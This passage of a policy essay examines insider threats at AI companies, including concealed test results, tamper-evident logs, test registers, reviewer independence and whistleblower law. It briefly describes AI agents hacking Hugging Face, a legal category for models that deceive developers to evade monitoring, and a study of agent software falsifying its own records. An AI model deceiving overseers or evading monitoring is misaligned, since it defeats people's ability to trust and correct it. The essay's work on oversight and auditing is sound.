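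At level 4, employees may work remotely only from approved, fixed locations. The company restricts foreign travel, reviews what staff publish, requires them to report relationships, and screens them as they leave secure rooms. Level 5 ends remote work on the protected insights and adds further travel restrictions and on-site living quarters. Nobody in a top compartment may work in another. These conditions are closer to those at a weapons laboratory than at a software company, and many researchers would surely refuse them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not recommend a particular level. They report that experts who wanted strong security generally accepted that it would be very costly, and that the dispute was over whether a given company's secrets justified the cost.

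Two of the level 4 measures would affect suppression in opposite directions. Compulsory vacations and job rotation expose irregularities while the usual person is away. The evaluator who told nobody about the thirteen answers would have to hand over her tests for two weeks, and her replacement might open the folder. The other measure is the "canary trap", false information that a company plants to trace leaks. If a company planted false test results, its staff could no longer trust the real ones, and an honest whistleblower might take a fake to a regulator. Safety results should probably be exempt from canary traps.

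### What the companies have said

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists ten security controls behind ASL-3, the stronger of its two sets of safeguards. A second employee must approve requests for access to model weights, and the network limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems. Only approved devices can connect to systems that hold the weights, and people with special privileges must log in again every hour. Several of the controls go well beyond RAND's security level 2.

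But the report claims protection only against most attackers without state backing and against "unsophisticated insiders". Sophisticated insiders were out of scope, because stopping them would take investments "beyond what we've currently achieved". The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because Anthropic defines these insiders by their access and not their skill. They are people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover the employees who could most easily reach the weights.

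Anthropic still applied the second-employee rule to those people, even though they were "out of scope". But RAND's level 3 is meant to stop insiders, and RAND gives a senior member of the research team as an example. By Anthropic's own account, then, its security against insiders fell short of level 3 in February. A new version of its safety framework took effect the same month. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi, Anthropic uses the framework to recommend that the whole industry protect models against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and names RAND's level 4. Anthropic thus recommended much stronger security for the industry than it had achieved itself, and it deserves some credit for admitting this.

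The February statement may no longer describe Anthropic's security. In August the company published a second risk report, covering February to July, that disclosed a different problem with insiders. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons did not run on any of Anthropic's human-feedback platforms, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, according to a security blogger's summary on rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

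For eleven months, far more people used Anthropic's models without these filters than the company realized. These people were also insiders, though there is no evidence they could copy the models' weights.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are less specific than Anthropic in the passages that Delaney and colleagues quote from their safety frameworks. OpenAI requires safeguards to be "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. Google DeepMind's passage is about a model that undermines human control during internal use, not an employee. In these passages, neither company states which insiders it believes it could stop. Anthropic may look like the weakest of the three only because it was the most candid.

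### What a regulator could ask for

Delaney and colleagues' April 2026 guide lists the evidence about insiders that a company should report, grouped under means, motive and opportunity.

| Heading | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Means | How much the internal model helps with biological, chemical or cyber harm, compared with public models; whether it refuses harmful requests from authorized staff |
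| Motive | Background checks for high-risk jobs; violations of security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm; how the company identifies and handles worrying behavior, and how many people it flagged |
| Opportunity: access | Rules on who can use a model, retrain it or reach its weights, with approximate numbers for each; how many people can use versions with weaker filters |
| Opportunity: safeguards | Logging and monitoring; limits on data transfers; approval by several people; training against manipulation and coercion, with a confidential channel for staff who think someone is targeting them |
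| Opportunity: tests | Simulated attacks by insiders, including some with a state's help; past breaches and the company's response |

These numbers are worth asking for, as Anthropic's missing filters suggest. If Anthropic had been required to count every three months how many people could use a model with weaker filters, it might have discovered sooner that 50,000 people could.

Delaney and colleagues want companies to send this material to regulators in a separate, confidential annex, because a malicious insider could exploit details of access rules, monitoring and vetting. They point out that, for the same reason, companies rarely publish the results of penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in.

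This argument is persuasive for the details of a monitoring system but much less so for totals. A thief would gain little from learning that about 40 people can copy the weights, but outsiders could see whether the number was rising. Confidentiality also prevents employees from checking what the company says about them. An engineer may know that the second approver never refuses a request, but she can't object to a false claim in a document she isn't allowed to read. Publishing the totals and keeping the mechanisms in the annex seems a reasonable compromise.

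A high number of flagged people could mean that a company has many dangerous staff or that its program flags people too readily, and the number might include whistleblowers. The list covers how many people can access the weights but leaves out how many can read the results of dangerous-capability evaluations.

### Eight years at the Energy Department

The US Energy Department, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons sites, has more than 13,000 employees and over 120,000 contractors. It set up an insider-threat program in 2014, but in May 2023 the Government Accountability Office found that the program still fell short of 7 of the 26 minimum standards for federal agencies. The department could not confirm that everyone with a security clearance had taken the required training. It also didn't know how many stand-alone classified networks it had, so it couldn't tell how many were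 unmonitored.

Outside reviewers had already given the Energy Department about 50 findings and recommendations, but it kept no complete list of them. By the end of 2019 it had finished only 10 of the 55 tasks in its own plan, and then it stopped tracking them. NASA, one of the reviewers, ended its help early because so little had changed. Department officials had told NASA that the program's staff didn't need more documentation because they already knew what to do, and that more documentation could lead to more accountability.

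Secrecy was part of the problem. The official running the program worked in the security office, while the center that analyzed possible threats belonged to the counterintelligence office. Counterintelligence staff sometimes withheld information to protect an investigation, which is sensible in a single case. But the department's inspector general found that the official running the program had no access to the cases the center referred for action.

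In the meantime, the sites still had clearances, armed guards and the line-of-sight rule, which the program supplemented. The department has also improved since then. By spring 2026 it had carried out five of GAO's seven recommendations and part of the other two, according to GAO's list. A revised order in December 2024 put the analysis center under the official in charge.

A complete program was still not in place after eight years, despite a presidential order, repeated outside reviews and the need to protect nuclear weapons. An AI company is much smaller and might move faster, but its statement that it has such a program is weak evidence that the program works. Mitch and colleagues describe how a government regulator could check this through inspections, the regulator's own penetration tests and whistleblower reports. Staff are often the first to know that people are ignoring a rule, but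 they can report only what they can see.

### Two hundred people or eight

Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company drastically cuts the number of people with authorized access, for example to the "low tens". Others called this unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Suppose 200 people at the invented company from earlier could copy the new model's weights and read its test results, and the company now limits both kinds of access to the same eight people.

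This example assumes that each person who can copy the weights has a 1 in 2,000 chance of trying to steal them in a given year. It also assumes that the manager hides the thirteen answers and that each person who can read the results has a 6% chance of noticing. Anyone who notices has a one in three chance of telling someone with the power to act, which is the low end of the range in the 2010 federal survey, so each reader has a 2% chance of exposing the manager. If people act independently, the chance that at least one of *n* people does something is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, where *p* is each person's chance.

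| People who can copy weights | People who can read results | Chance of an attempted theft in a year | Chance that someone exposes the buried result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 9.5% | 98% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.4% | 15% |
| 8 | 200 | 0.4% | 98% |

Cutting both groups makes an attempted theft more than 20 times less likely, but the manager will then probably get away with concealing the results. The last row avoids this by setting access to the weights and the results separately, since nobody needs to be able to copy a model to read its test results.

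The probabilities are mostly invented, and the result is sensitive to them. Eight people who work closely with the tests would notice more than the average employee. If each had a 10% chance of exposing the manager, the group's chance would be 57%. A group of two hundred might be less likely to expose the manager than the table suggests, because each person could assume that somebody else had already spoken up. If that cut each person's chance to 0.5%, the group's chance would fall to 63%, only about six percentage points higher than for the group of eight.

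The comparison probably still makes the small group look better than it is. The eight may all report to the same manager and own shares whose value depends on the same launch, so one conversation could silence all of them. A company that insists on a small group should at least choose people who report to different managers and include some whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

### Restricting weights while sharing results

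Separating the two is practical because most staff can work with a model without being able to copy it. At RAND's level 3, authorized users reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. A second team could rerun the forty tasks through this software and check whether the model gives nine useful answers or thirteen. RAND says that such interfaces can greatly reduce the conflict between security and productivity, and they should do the same for the conflict between security and scrutiny.

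New hardware could further protect model weights without hiding any test results. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society to rank possible projects. Confidential computing, which protects weights inside special hardware even while the model is running, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-resistant device for holding weights ranked eighth.

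The results need more than one level of access. All 200 people could get a summary with the date, the model version, the threshold, and both graders' counts, with their reasons in general terms. The transcripts might help someone make a weapon, which a score like "thirteen of forty, threshold ten" does not, so they should go to a small group that includes people from outside the project. Only the few people who maintain the weights should be able to copy them.

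This arrangement has drawbacks. A summary that goes to 200 people will sometimes leak, and a thief or a rival can learn from it which model is worth having. The summary is also only as accurate as the numbers in it. If the manager changes thirteen to nine before it goes out, 200 people will read a false figure, and only someone with the transcripts or a reliable log can correct it.

Test results are harder to separate from algorithmic insights than from model weights. Like an insight, a test result is short, easy to remember and easy to pass on, and an explanation of why a model has become dangerous may reveal how the company trained it. A company that applied the upper levels of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework to everything would confine many safety findings to compartments. Whistleblower protections would still apply, because the levels are cumulative, but they do little for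 an employee who never sees the result. At level 5, nobody in a top compartment could compare what the training team knows with what the testers found. A company could keep test summaries outside the compartments and let a few safety reviewers read across compartments, but it would then not meet level 5 as written.

Companies can also get outside scrutiny without publishing sensitive information by sharing it with reviewers who agree to keep it secret. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) says that Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of a report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic also shared non-public material about a section of its February risk report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026)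 said that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The public thus learned that reviewers who had seen some of Anthropic's confidential material were not convinced, while the material itself stayed confidential.

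## Logs, test registers and second reviewers

An outside reviewer can judge only the material a company hands over. To notice a missing result, the reviewer needs a record of the tests the company planned and ran, and it must be one that nobody inside could edit without detection. Colleagues inside the company need the same record.

### Theft leaves a trace, but silence may not

Security monitoring mostly looks for events. A theft produces events, so Google could trace Ding's uploads from old records. The evaluator who tells nobody about the thirteen answers does nothing that stands out, and her logins and file transfers look the same as usual. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Insider Threat* (Baweja, Barr and Murphy, 2025), a study for nuclear sites, notes that such systems can detect only observable behavior.

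A manager who softens a report leaves a trace, but managers edit reports every day, so an alarm for edited reports would be useless. To catch suppression, a company needs a test register that lists in advance which results should arrive, so that a missing one is noticeable. It also needs a tamper-evident log that makes later changes to those results detectable.

### A log with three entries

A tamper-evident log is a record in which an auditor can detect later changes or deletions. The simplest kind uses hashes, short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single character gives a different one.

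*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes such a log for AI models, with entries for test results and for human decisions such as approvals. The software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous fingerprint, which links the entries in a chain. The first entry uses a fixed starting word in place of a previous fingerprint. The fingerprints below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

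| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes 13 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test of forty tasks starts | Starting word | 4f1a | 4f1a |
| 2. Model gives useful help on 13 tasks | 4f1a | b83c | 20e7 |
| 3. Report goes to the executives | b83c | 91d5 | 6a0b |

Suppose the manager changes 13 to 9 a week later. Anyone who recalculates the chain gets 20e7 for the second entry instead of the stored b83c. The manager could replace b83c with 20e7, but then the third entry would no longer match, because its fingerprint depends on b83c. To make the log consistent again, the manager would have to recalculate every later entry too, and the chain would then end in 6a0b instead of 91d5.

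That exposes the change only if somebody else has kept a copy of 91d5. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges this weakness in its own software. The same administrators control the log and the program that checks it, so they could rewrite the log from any point and recalculate the chain. The remedy is to send the latest fingerprint regularly to a second party. An AI company could send it to an auditor or regulator without disclosing the test, because nobody can turn a fingerprint back into the entry.

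Deleting the newest entries is even easier than changing an old one. If the manager removes entries 2 and 3, entry 1 is still a valid chain. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) makes the same point about logs that lose their latest entries by accident. To detect the deletion, an auditor who recalculates the chain also needs to know the latest fingerprint, or the number of entries, from another source. Ojewale and colleagues write that recalculating the chain can confirm that nobody has altered or shortened the log, but for shortening this is true only under that condition.

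A chain also doesn't ensure that anyone checks it, and *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) stresses that tampering goes undetected if nobody examines the log. With the paper's design, proving that one entry belongs to a log of 80 million takes about 3 kilobytes of data, compared with 800 megabytes for an ordinary chain. But a company can check the fingerprints without reading the entries, so it can have perfectly preserved records of a danger that nobody has read, as Anthropic did for seven months after its models' January break-in.

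The most serious limit is that an entry can be false when someone writes it. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hearsay* with a program that runs AI agents and records what they do. They made the program falsify its records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain of fingerprints still passed verification in all 28 runs.

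Careful reading was a weak safeguard. When the researchers made one change to each of a set of other records, the AI reader that was best at telling altered records from clean ones noticed about half of the changes. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, noticed 37%. Comparing each record with a second one, which the researchers kept outside the agent software, worked far better. In one set of runs, this caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records.

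The comparison also found gaps that nobody had planted. In 19 of 28 runs, the widely used program SWE-agent saved records that lacked some of the model's actions. An AI company that uses such software for its tests could therefore have incomplete transcripts without anyone intending it.

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives a short proof that a second record is necessary. If the people under review write the only log, they can leave out an event, and an auditor will see the same log as if it had never happened. The paper recommends naming a second writer for every important kind of action and routinely comparing the two records. In the invented company, the team that runs the servers could keep its own log of every request to the model. If that log had forty requests on Tuesday evening and the testers' log had no result by Friday, somebody would have to explain why.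 The second record is independent only if the server team doesn't report to the testers' manager.

### Fifty-four alarms

Suppose a company has 5,000 staff, 5 of them malicious. Its monitoring flags 90% of the malicious people and 1% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 4.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Honest | About 50 | About 4,945 | 4,995 |

On average, only 4.5 of about 54 alarms (8%) are correct. The system wrongly flags a very small share of honest people, but they outnumber concealers a thousand to one. Audits that search ordinary models for planted secrets have the same problem.

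An alarm still raises the chance that a person is malicious from 0.1% to 8%, which justifies an hour of an analyst's time but not a suspension. If the system made a fresh judgment every month, and its errors were independent from month to month, it would flag about 11% of the honest staff, or nearly 570 people, at least once in a year. With a single judgment, cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would make nearly half of the alarms correct, so reducing false alarms helps far more than catching every thief would.

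These assumptions are generous compared with polygraph screening. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, a statement for the National Academies committee he chaired, Fienberg (2002) described a hypothetical agency with the same base rate, 10 spies among 10,000 employees. Because spies are so rare, a test sensitive enough to catch 8 of them would fail about 1,600 people, almost all of them innocent. A threshold set so that only about 40 innocent people failed would catch 2 spies.

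Baweja and colleagues conclude that organizations should not use AI to predict who will become an insider threat, because the events are too rare, the data too sparse and the false alarms too harmful. They would have AI supply information to trained people who make the decision. That seems right for theft, but even this use of AI may achieve little against suppression, because it would probably almost never detect someone who just stays silent, while honest staff would set off as many false alarms as before.

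### The cost to honest staff

Monitoring employees' messages can also expose the people a company most needs to hear from. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which is based on a report in The Information that cites one person, describes a system for tracing leaks at OpenAI. The security team reportedly gives published articles about the company's internal affairs to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email. The tool then suggests which files contained the information and who had access to them. It isn't clear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

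Companies have good reasons to look for the source of leaks, which can include trade secrets. But the same search could also identify the source of a newspaper story about a buried test result, especially if few people had seen the result. Staff who know the company can search this way may decide not to write down a concern.

Whistleblowers would also trigger alarms. If ten of the 5,000 employees were copying test results for a regulator, and the system flagged them as reliably as it flags thieves, it would flag nine of them, twice the number of thieves it would flag. Baweja and colleagues warn that monitoring can be used for harassment or retribution, and that it may flag cultural differences or the behavior of neurodivergent staff as suspicious. They recommend collecting only data that matters for security and having someone independent oversee how the system is used.

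One practical safeguard is to log the searches as well. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording who inspects which evidence. If the security team had to give a reason for each search of an employee's messages, and someone outside the team reviewed those reasons, it would be harder for a manager to use the searches to find a critic. A log of tests is much less intrusive than searching messages, because it need only record the model version, the time, the score and the names of those who signed it.

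### A register of planned tests

A test register is a list of planned tests, fixed before anyone runs them. Someone later checks the results against the list. If a company registers 40 tests of a new model and only 37 results arrive by the due date, the person who keeps the register asks about the other three. They may be missing because a server crashed, a tester is on leave, or a manager found a result alarming and withheld it. The keeper asks about every missing result, so the question doesn't accuse anyone of hiding one.

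A useful entry would state which version of the model the team will test, how many tasks and attempts the test includes, how graders will score the answers, what score counts as a warning, and when the result is due. Recording these details in advance prevents some of the subtler kinds of suppression. Someone who proposes a new threshold after seeing thirteen useful answers would have to change the register, where others could see the change. A register would also have exposed the late choice of a cut-off date in Merck's Vioxx trial.

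AI tests need this protection more than most experiments do because they are so easy to repeat. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) points out that running one more variation costs almost nothing, so researchers can keep trying different instructions and settings until they get the result they want. In the invented test, suppose the model has a 32.5% chance of giving useful help on each of the forty tasks, for an average of thirteen. A single run would then score below ten about 12% of the time. With ten runs, there is a 71% chance that at least one scores below ten, and someone could report only that one. (Real tasks differ in difficulty, which would make the scores vary somewhat less.) The paper's template requires researchers to fix the model and the exact instructions in advance and to disclose any pilot tests. They may still explore, as long as they label the exploration.

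AI companies have little experience with registering tests in advance. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes this as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting scheme, asks whether developers publicly registered a plan before they built an evaluation. A public plan for a biological weapons test could itself be dangerous, but the company could keep the plan private and give an outsider a digital fingerprint of it. In a later dispute, the company could produce the plan and the outsider could use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody had changed it.

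### How people could get around a register

The obvious way to evade a test register is to run tests without registering them, then register only those that turn out well. Comparing the register with the server log would expose this, provided the comparison checks that every planned test has a run and every run has a planned test. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a related argument about registering risky research with a government. Anyone who avoids registration has already committed a flagrant violation, so they will find it harder to claim an innocent mistake. A company would need an easy-to-use category for informal experiments. Otherwise, its engineers would break the rule daily, and an unregistered test would no longer suggest concealment.

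Half-hearted testing is harder to catch. A team can register a test, give the model one short attempt at each task, and accurately report a low score. Fixing the number of attempts in the register helps a little, but someone still has to judge whether that number is adequate. The choice of model version also matters, because refusals can mask a dangerous ability if a team tests only the version with safeguards. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that leading companies rarely tested their models both before and after adding safeguards.

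A register also can't detect a false summary. All 40 results could arrive on time even if one listed nine useful answers instead of thirteen. Someone has to compare the summary with the transcripts, and outsiders often can't. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, notes that companies often present results from private tests with limited documentation. One remedy is to put a fingerprint of the complete transcripts in the log as soon as the test ends, then have a second person grade a sample. The sample should include every result just below a threshold, where a small change in the count matters most.

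A test register covers only planned tests. It would not have helped with the studies that Meta's lawyers allegedly prevented, and it won't include a danger that an engineer notices during ordinary work.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medicine has much more experience with registers. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Researchers on the later trials had all listed them on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, before publishing results, and had to declare a main outcome in advance.

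| | Published before 2000 | Published in 2000 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 25 |
| Registered before publication | 0 | 25 |
| Benefit on the main outcome | 17 (57%) | 2 (8%) |
| No significant effect | 12 | 22 |
| Harm | 1 | 1 |

The drop from 57% to 8% is very unlikely to be chance. Kaplan and Irvin's best evidence that registration contributed to it comes from the other outcomes in the registered trials. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure that was not the main outcome. If researchers could have chosen the main outcome after seeing the results, nearly half of the trials might have reported a success.

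Kaplan and Irvin don't claim that registration caused the drop, and there are other possible explanations. The share of trials using a placebo hardly changed (60% before and 64% after), which is evidence against the explanation that later trials compared new drugs with effective older ones, which are harder to beat. Journals' preference for positive results would have raised the share of positive results. Kaplan and Irvin take improvements in ordinary heart care more seriously, because a new treatment adds less when patients are already doing well. Another possible explanation is that the institute became more directly involved in running its trials around that time.

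The data can't settle the matter, because every trial after the dividing line was registered and none before it was. A trial counted as registered if it was registered before publication, even if patients had already enrolled, and 18 of the 25 registered trials had begun before 2000. Some researchers may therefore have seen part of their data before they registered. Very large trials also often fail to show a benefit. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, a later review of 120 such trials, only 33 significantly favored the treatment on the main outcome.

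Registration probably explains some of the drop, though nobody can say how much. AI companies also face the opposite temptation from drug companies, since they hope to find no danger rather than to find an effect. But in both fields, people who can choose among results after seeing them tend to choose the convenient ones, and a register makes that harder.

### What four reviewers are worth

If several reviewers see a result, only one has to speak up to expose a false summary. Suppose four people know that the manager has changed thirteen to nine, and each has a 60% chance of staying silent, which is within the range the federal survey suggests. If they decide independently, the chance that all four stay silent is 0.6⁴, or about 13%.

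They may not decide independently. Suppose that in 30% of cases some shared pressure, such as a launch that everyone's shares depend on, keeps all of them silent, and in the other 70% they decide independently. The chance that nobody speaks is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6⁴, or 39%.

| Reviewers who know | All silent if independent | All silent with shared pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 72% |
| 2 | 36% | 55% |
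| 4 | 13% | 39% |
| 8 | 2% | 31% |

The chance that all four reviewers stay silent rises from 13% to 39% partly because each is now silent 72% of the time instead of 60%. If they acted independently, that change would raise the chance to only 27%. The rest of the increase comes from their falling silent together. Adding reviewers can't lower the chance below 30%. Doubling their number to eight lowers it from 39% to 31%, while halving the shared pressure and keeping four reviewers lowers it to 26%.

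The probabilities are invented, but research on other kinds of redundancy suggests that this problem is common. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* argues that adding guards at nuclear sites can make them less secure. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists three reasons Sagan gave: one failure can disable several guards, each guard may leave the work to the others, and an organization that feels safer may take more risks. A simulation supported two of the three. An AI company could make the third mistake if it launched a riskier model because four people had signed the report.

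AI reviewers are easy to add, but they can make the same mistakes as each other. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine AI judges and calculated that it was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, about 5% of the total. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

The best evidence on how to make reviewers independent comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. A report of nine useful answers, when the threshold is ten, is uncomfortably similar.

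The researchers then changed the rules for 233 of 473 plants. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other inspectors recheck a random sample of the readings, according to 3ie, an organization that funds evaluations of development programs. In the second year the auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy. Under the new rules, auditors reported more truthfully and plants cut their pollution. Because the changes came as a package, the experiment doesn't show which of them mattered most. Pollution is also easier to measure again than the usefulness of an AI model's answer about a weapon.

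The first requirement for independent review at an AI company is that the manager whose project is under review doesn't choose the reviewers, pay them or decide on their promotion. That rules out a panel drawn entirely from one team. It is also a reason to doubt outside reviews done on the company's own terms, such as the one that, according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI arranged after the Hugging Face attack. At least some reviewers should have no shares whose value depends on the launch. Each should grade the original transcripts before hearing the others' scores, so that one confident biologist doesn't determine all four grades.

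Each reviewer should also have to sign a separate statement of the number they found and send it directly to someone outside the project, such as a board member. A reviewer who wanted to stay silent would then have to sign a false number or leave a gap in the register.

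## Reporting channels and the laws behind them

A reviewer who reports an unwelcome result over her manager's head takes a risk whose size depends partly on the law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the companies that build the most advanced models. In the European Union, the AI Act works together with an older whistleblower directive and a voluntary Code of Practice. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a bill in the US Congress.

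| | California | New York | European Union | Federal bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees who handle the risk of serious incidents; other employees under general labor law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors, under general labor law | Employees, contractors, trainees, applicants and former staff | Employees and contractors |
| What they may report | Danger from a catastrophic risk; breaches of SB 53 | Breaches of any law; a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breaches of the AI Act, including likely future ones | Breaches of federal law; failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security gaps that could allow theft |
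| To whom | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Supervisors and public bodies | The employer, the authorities and, in some cases, the public | Managers, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
| Does a danger that breaks no law count? | Yes, if it is catastrophic | Yes | Not by itself | Yes |
| Remedy for reprisal | Court order, legal fees, and remedies under other laws | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages | Compensation and other remedies under national law | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
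| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Labor law in force; RAISE Act from January 2027 | In force; the directive has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Proposed in May 2025 |

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so staff in New York rely on section 740 of the state's labor law, which covers every industry. Delaney and colleagues describe the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 as "substantially identical" in the duties they place on companies concerning internal use. However, New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

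The EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and a dangerous finding is not in itself a breach. This limit may matter little in practice, because the AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models, and concealing a dangerous result would probably violate that requirement. The directive also protects some people who go public, for instance when the authorities fail to act in time or the public faces imminent danger. It is unclear how much it protects someone who works in San Francisco for an American company.

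The Code of Practice adds a commitment not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. It also requires companies to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. But the Code binds only its signatories, and Meta refused to sign.

### Whom SB 53 protects

SB 53 applies to companies that train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties fall only on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which it calls large frontier developers. The law as enacted, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives special protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

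The evaluator in the invented example would almost certainly qualify. The engineer who maintains the test servers might not, and someone who comes across a danger while using an internal model for ordinary work might not either. Contractors don't qualify. A California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the late changes to the bill.

A covered employee can report that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if those activities break no law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

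The definition excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from other public sources, so the disagreement between the two graders is legally relevant. If four of the thirteen answers only repeat textbook material, those four don't count. The evaluator doesn't have to resolve the disagreement herself, though, because the law requires only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists.

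She can also report that the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, which will often be easier. These rules require a large developer to follow its own safety framework. If the framework treats ten useful answers as a warning and the company ignores thirteen, the evaluator can report that without showing that 50 people might die. Unfortunately, this requirement also gives companies a reason to promise less, since, as Delaney and colleagues point out, neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act sets a minimum standard for the plan.

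SB 53 protects disclosures only if they go to the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or fix the problem. The list leaves out journalists, outside assessors such as METR, and even the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that receives companies' incident reports. An employee worried about a danger should therefore go to the Attorney General rather than to that office.

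California's general whistleblower law still protects employees outside the covered group when they report that a company has broken a law, including SB 53. But these employees lack the special protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

An employee whose company retaliates against her for reporting can sue and ask the court to stop the retaliation while the case continues. She must show that her report probably contributed to how the company treated her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have treated her the same way without the report. If she wins, the court can order the company to pay her legal fees. She gets no share of any penalty, though she might under the SEC's reward program.

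### The anonymous channel

Large developers must give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Whoever reports receives monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response, which should help with the common belief that nothing will happen. Employers must also notify covered employees of their rights, either through a permanent notice at work or in writing every year. Luskin (2025) criticizes the law's whistleblower rules overall but praises it for protecting internal reports and requiring these notices.

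SB 53 doesn't specify who must run the channel, so a company could still give the job to its own lawyers. Anonymity also remains hard to preserve in a small team.

### What a company must tell the state

A company has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

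- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them, and this leads to death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives the company to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

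Of these incidents, only the deceptive model must be reported before anyone is harmed. A company that discovered a theft of its model weights would not have to file an incident report if the thief had not yet used them to hurt anyone. Thirteen useful answers in a test would not count as an incident either. According to the Legislature's analysis, some of these categories were broader in earlier versions of the bill, and late changes limited them to events that result in harm.

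The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of the definition. The state said that the attack did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The public learned about it through voluntary disclosures. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and KQED reports that OpenAI's disclosure came days later.

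The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked the state that August to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Those changes would have covered the attack but not a bad test result. OpenAI made the request with only days left in California's legislative session.

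The 15 days start at discovery, so a company that monitors its models poorly will have less to report. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that nonprofits such as METR have told Congress that many AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on instructions to control their behavior.

A dangerous test result is more likely to reach the state through another duty, which requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. A model can be in use for weeks before the next summary is due, and the developer could reduce thirteen answers to a vague sentence.

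The summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests, so the evaluator can't check whether they match her result. Earlier versions of the bill would have required public disclosure of these assessments. A company has to publish a report summarizing its risk assessments and their results only when it releases a model, not when it keeps one for its own use.

### Misleading statements and penalties

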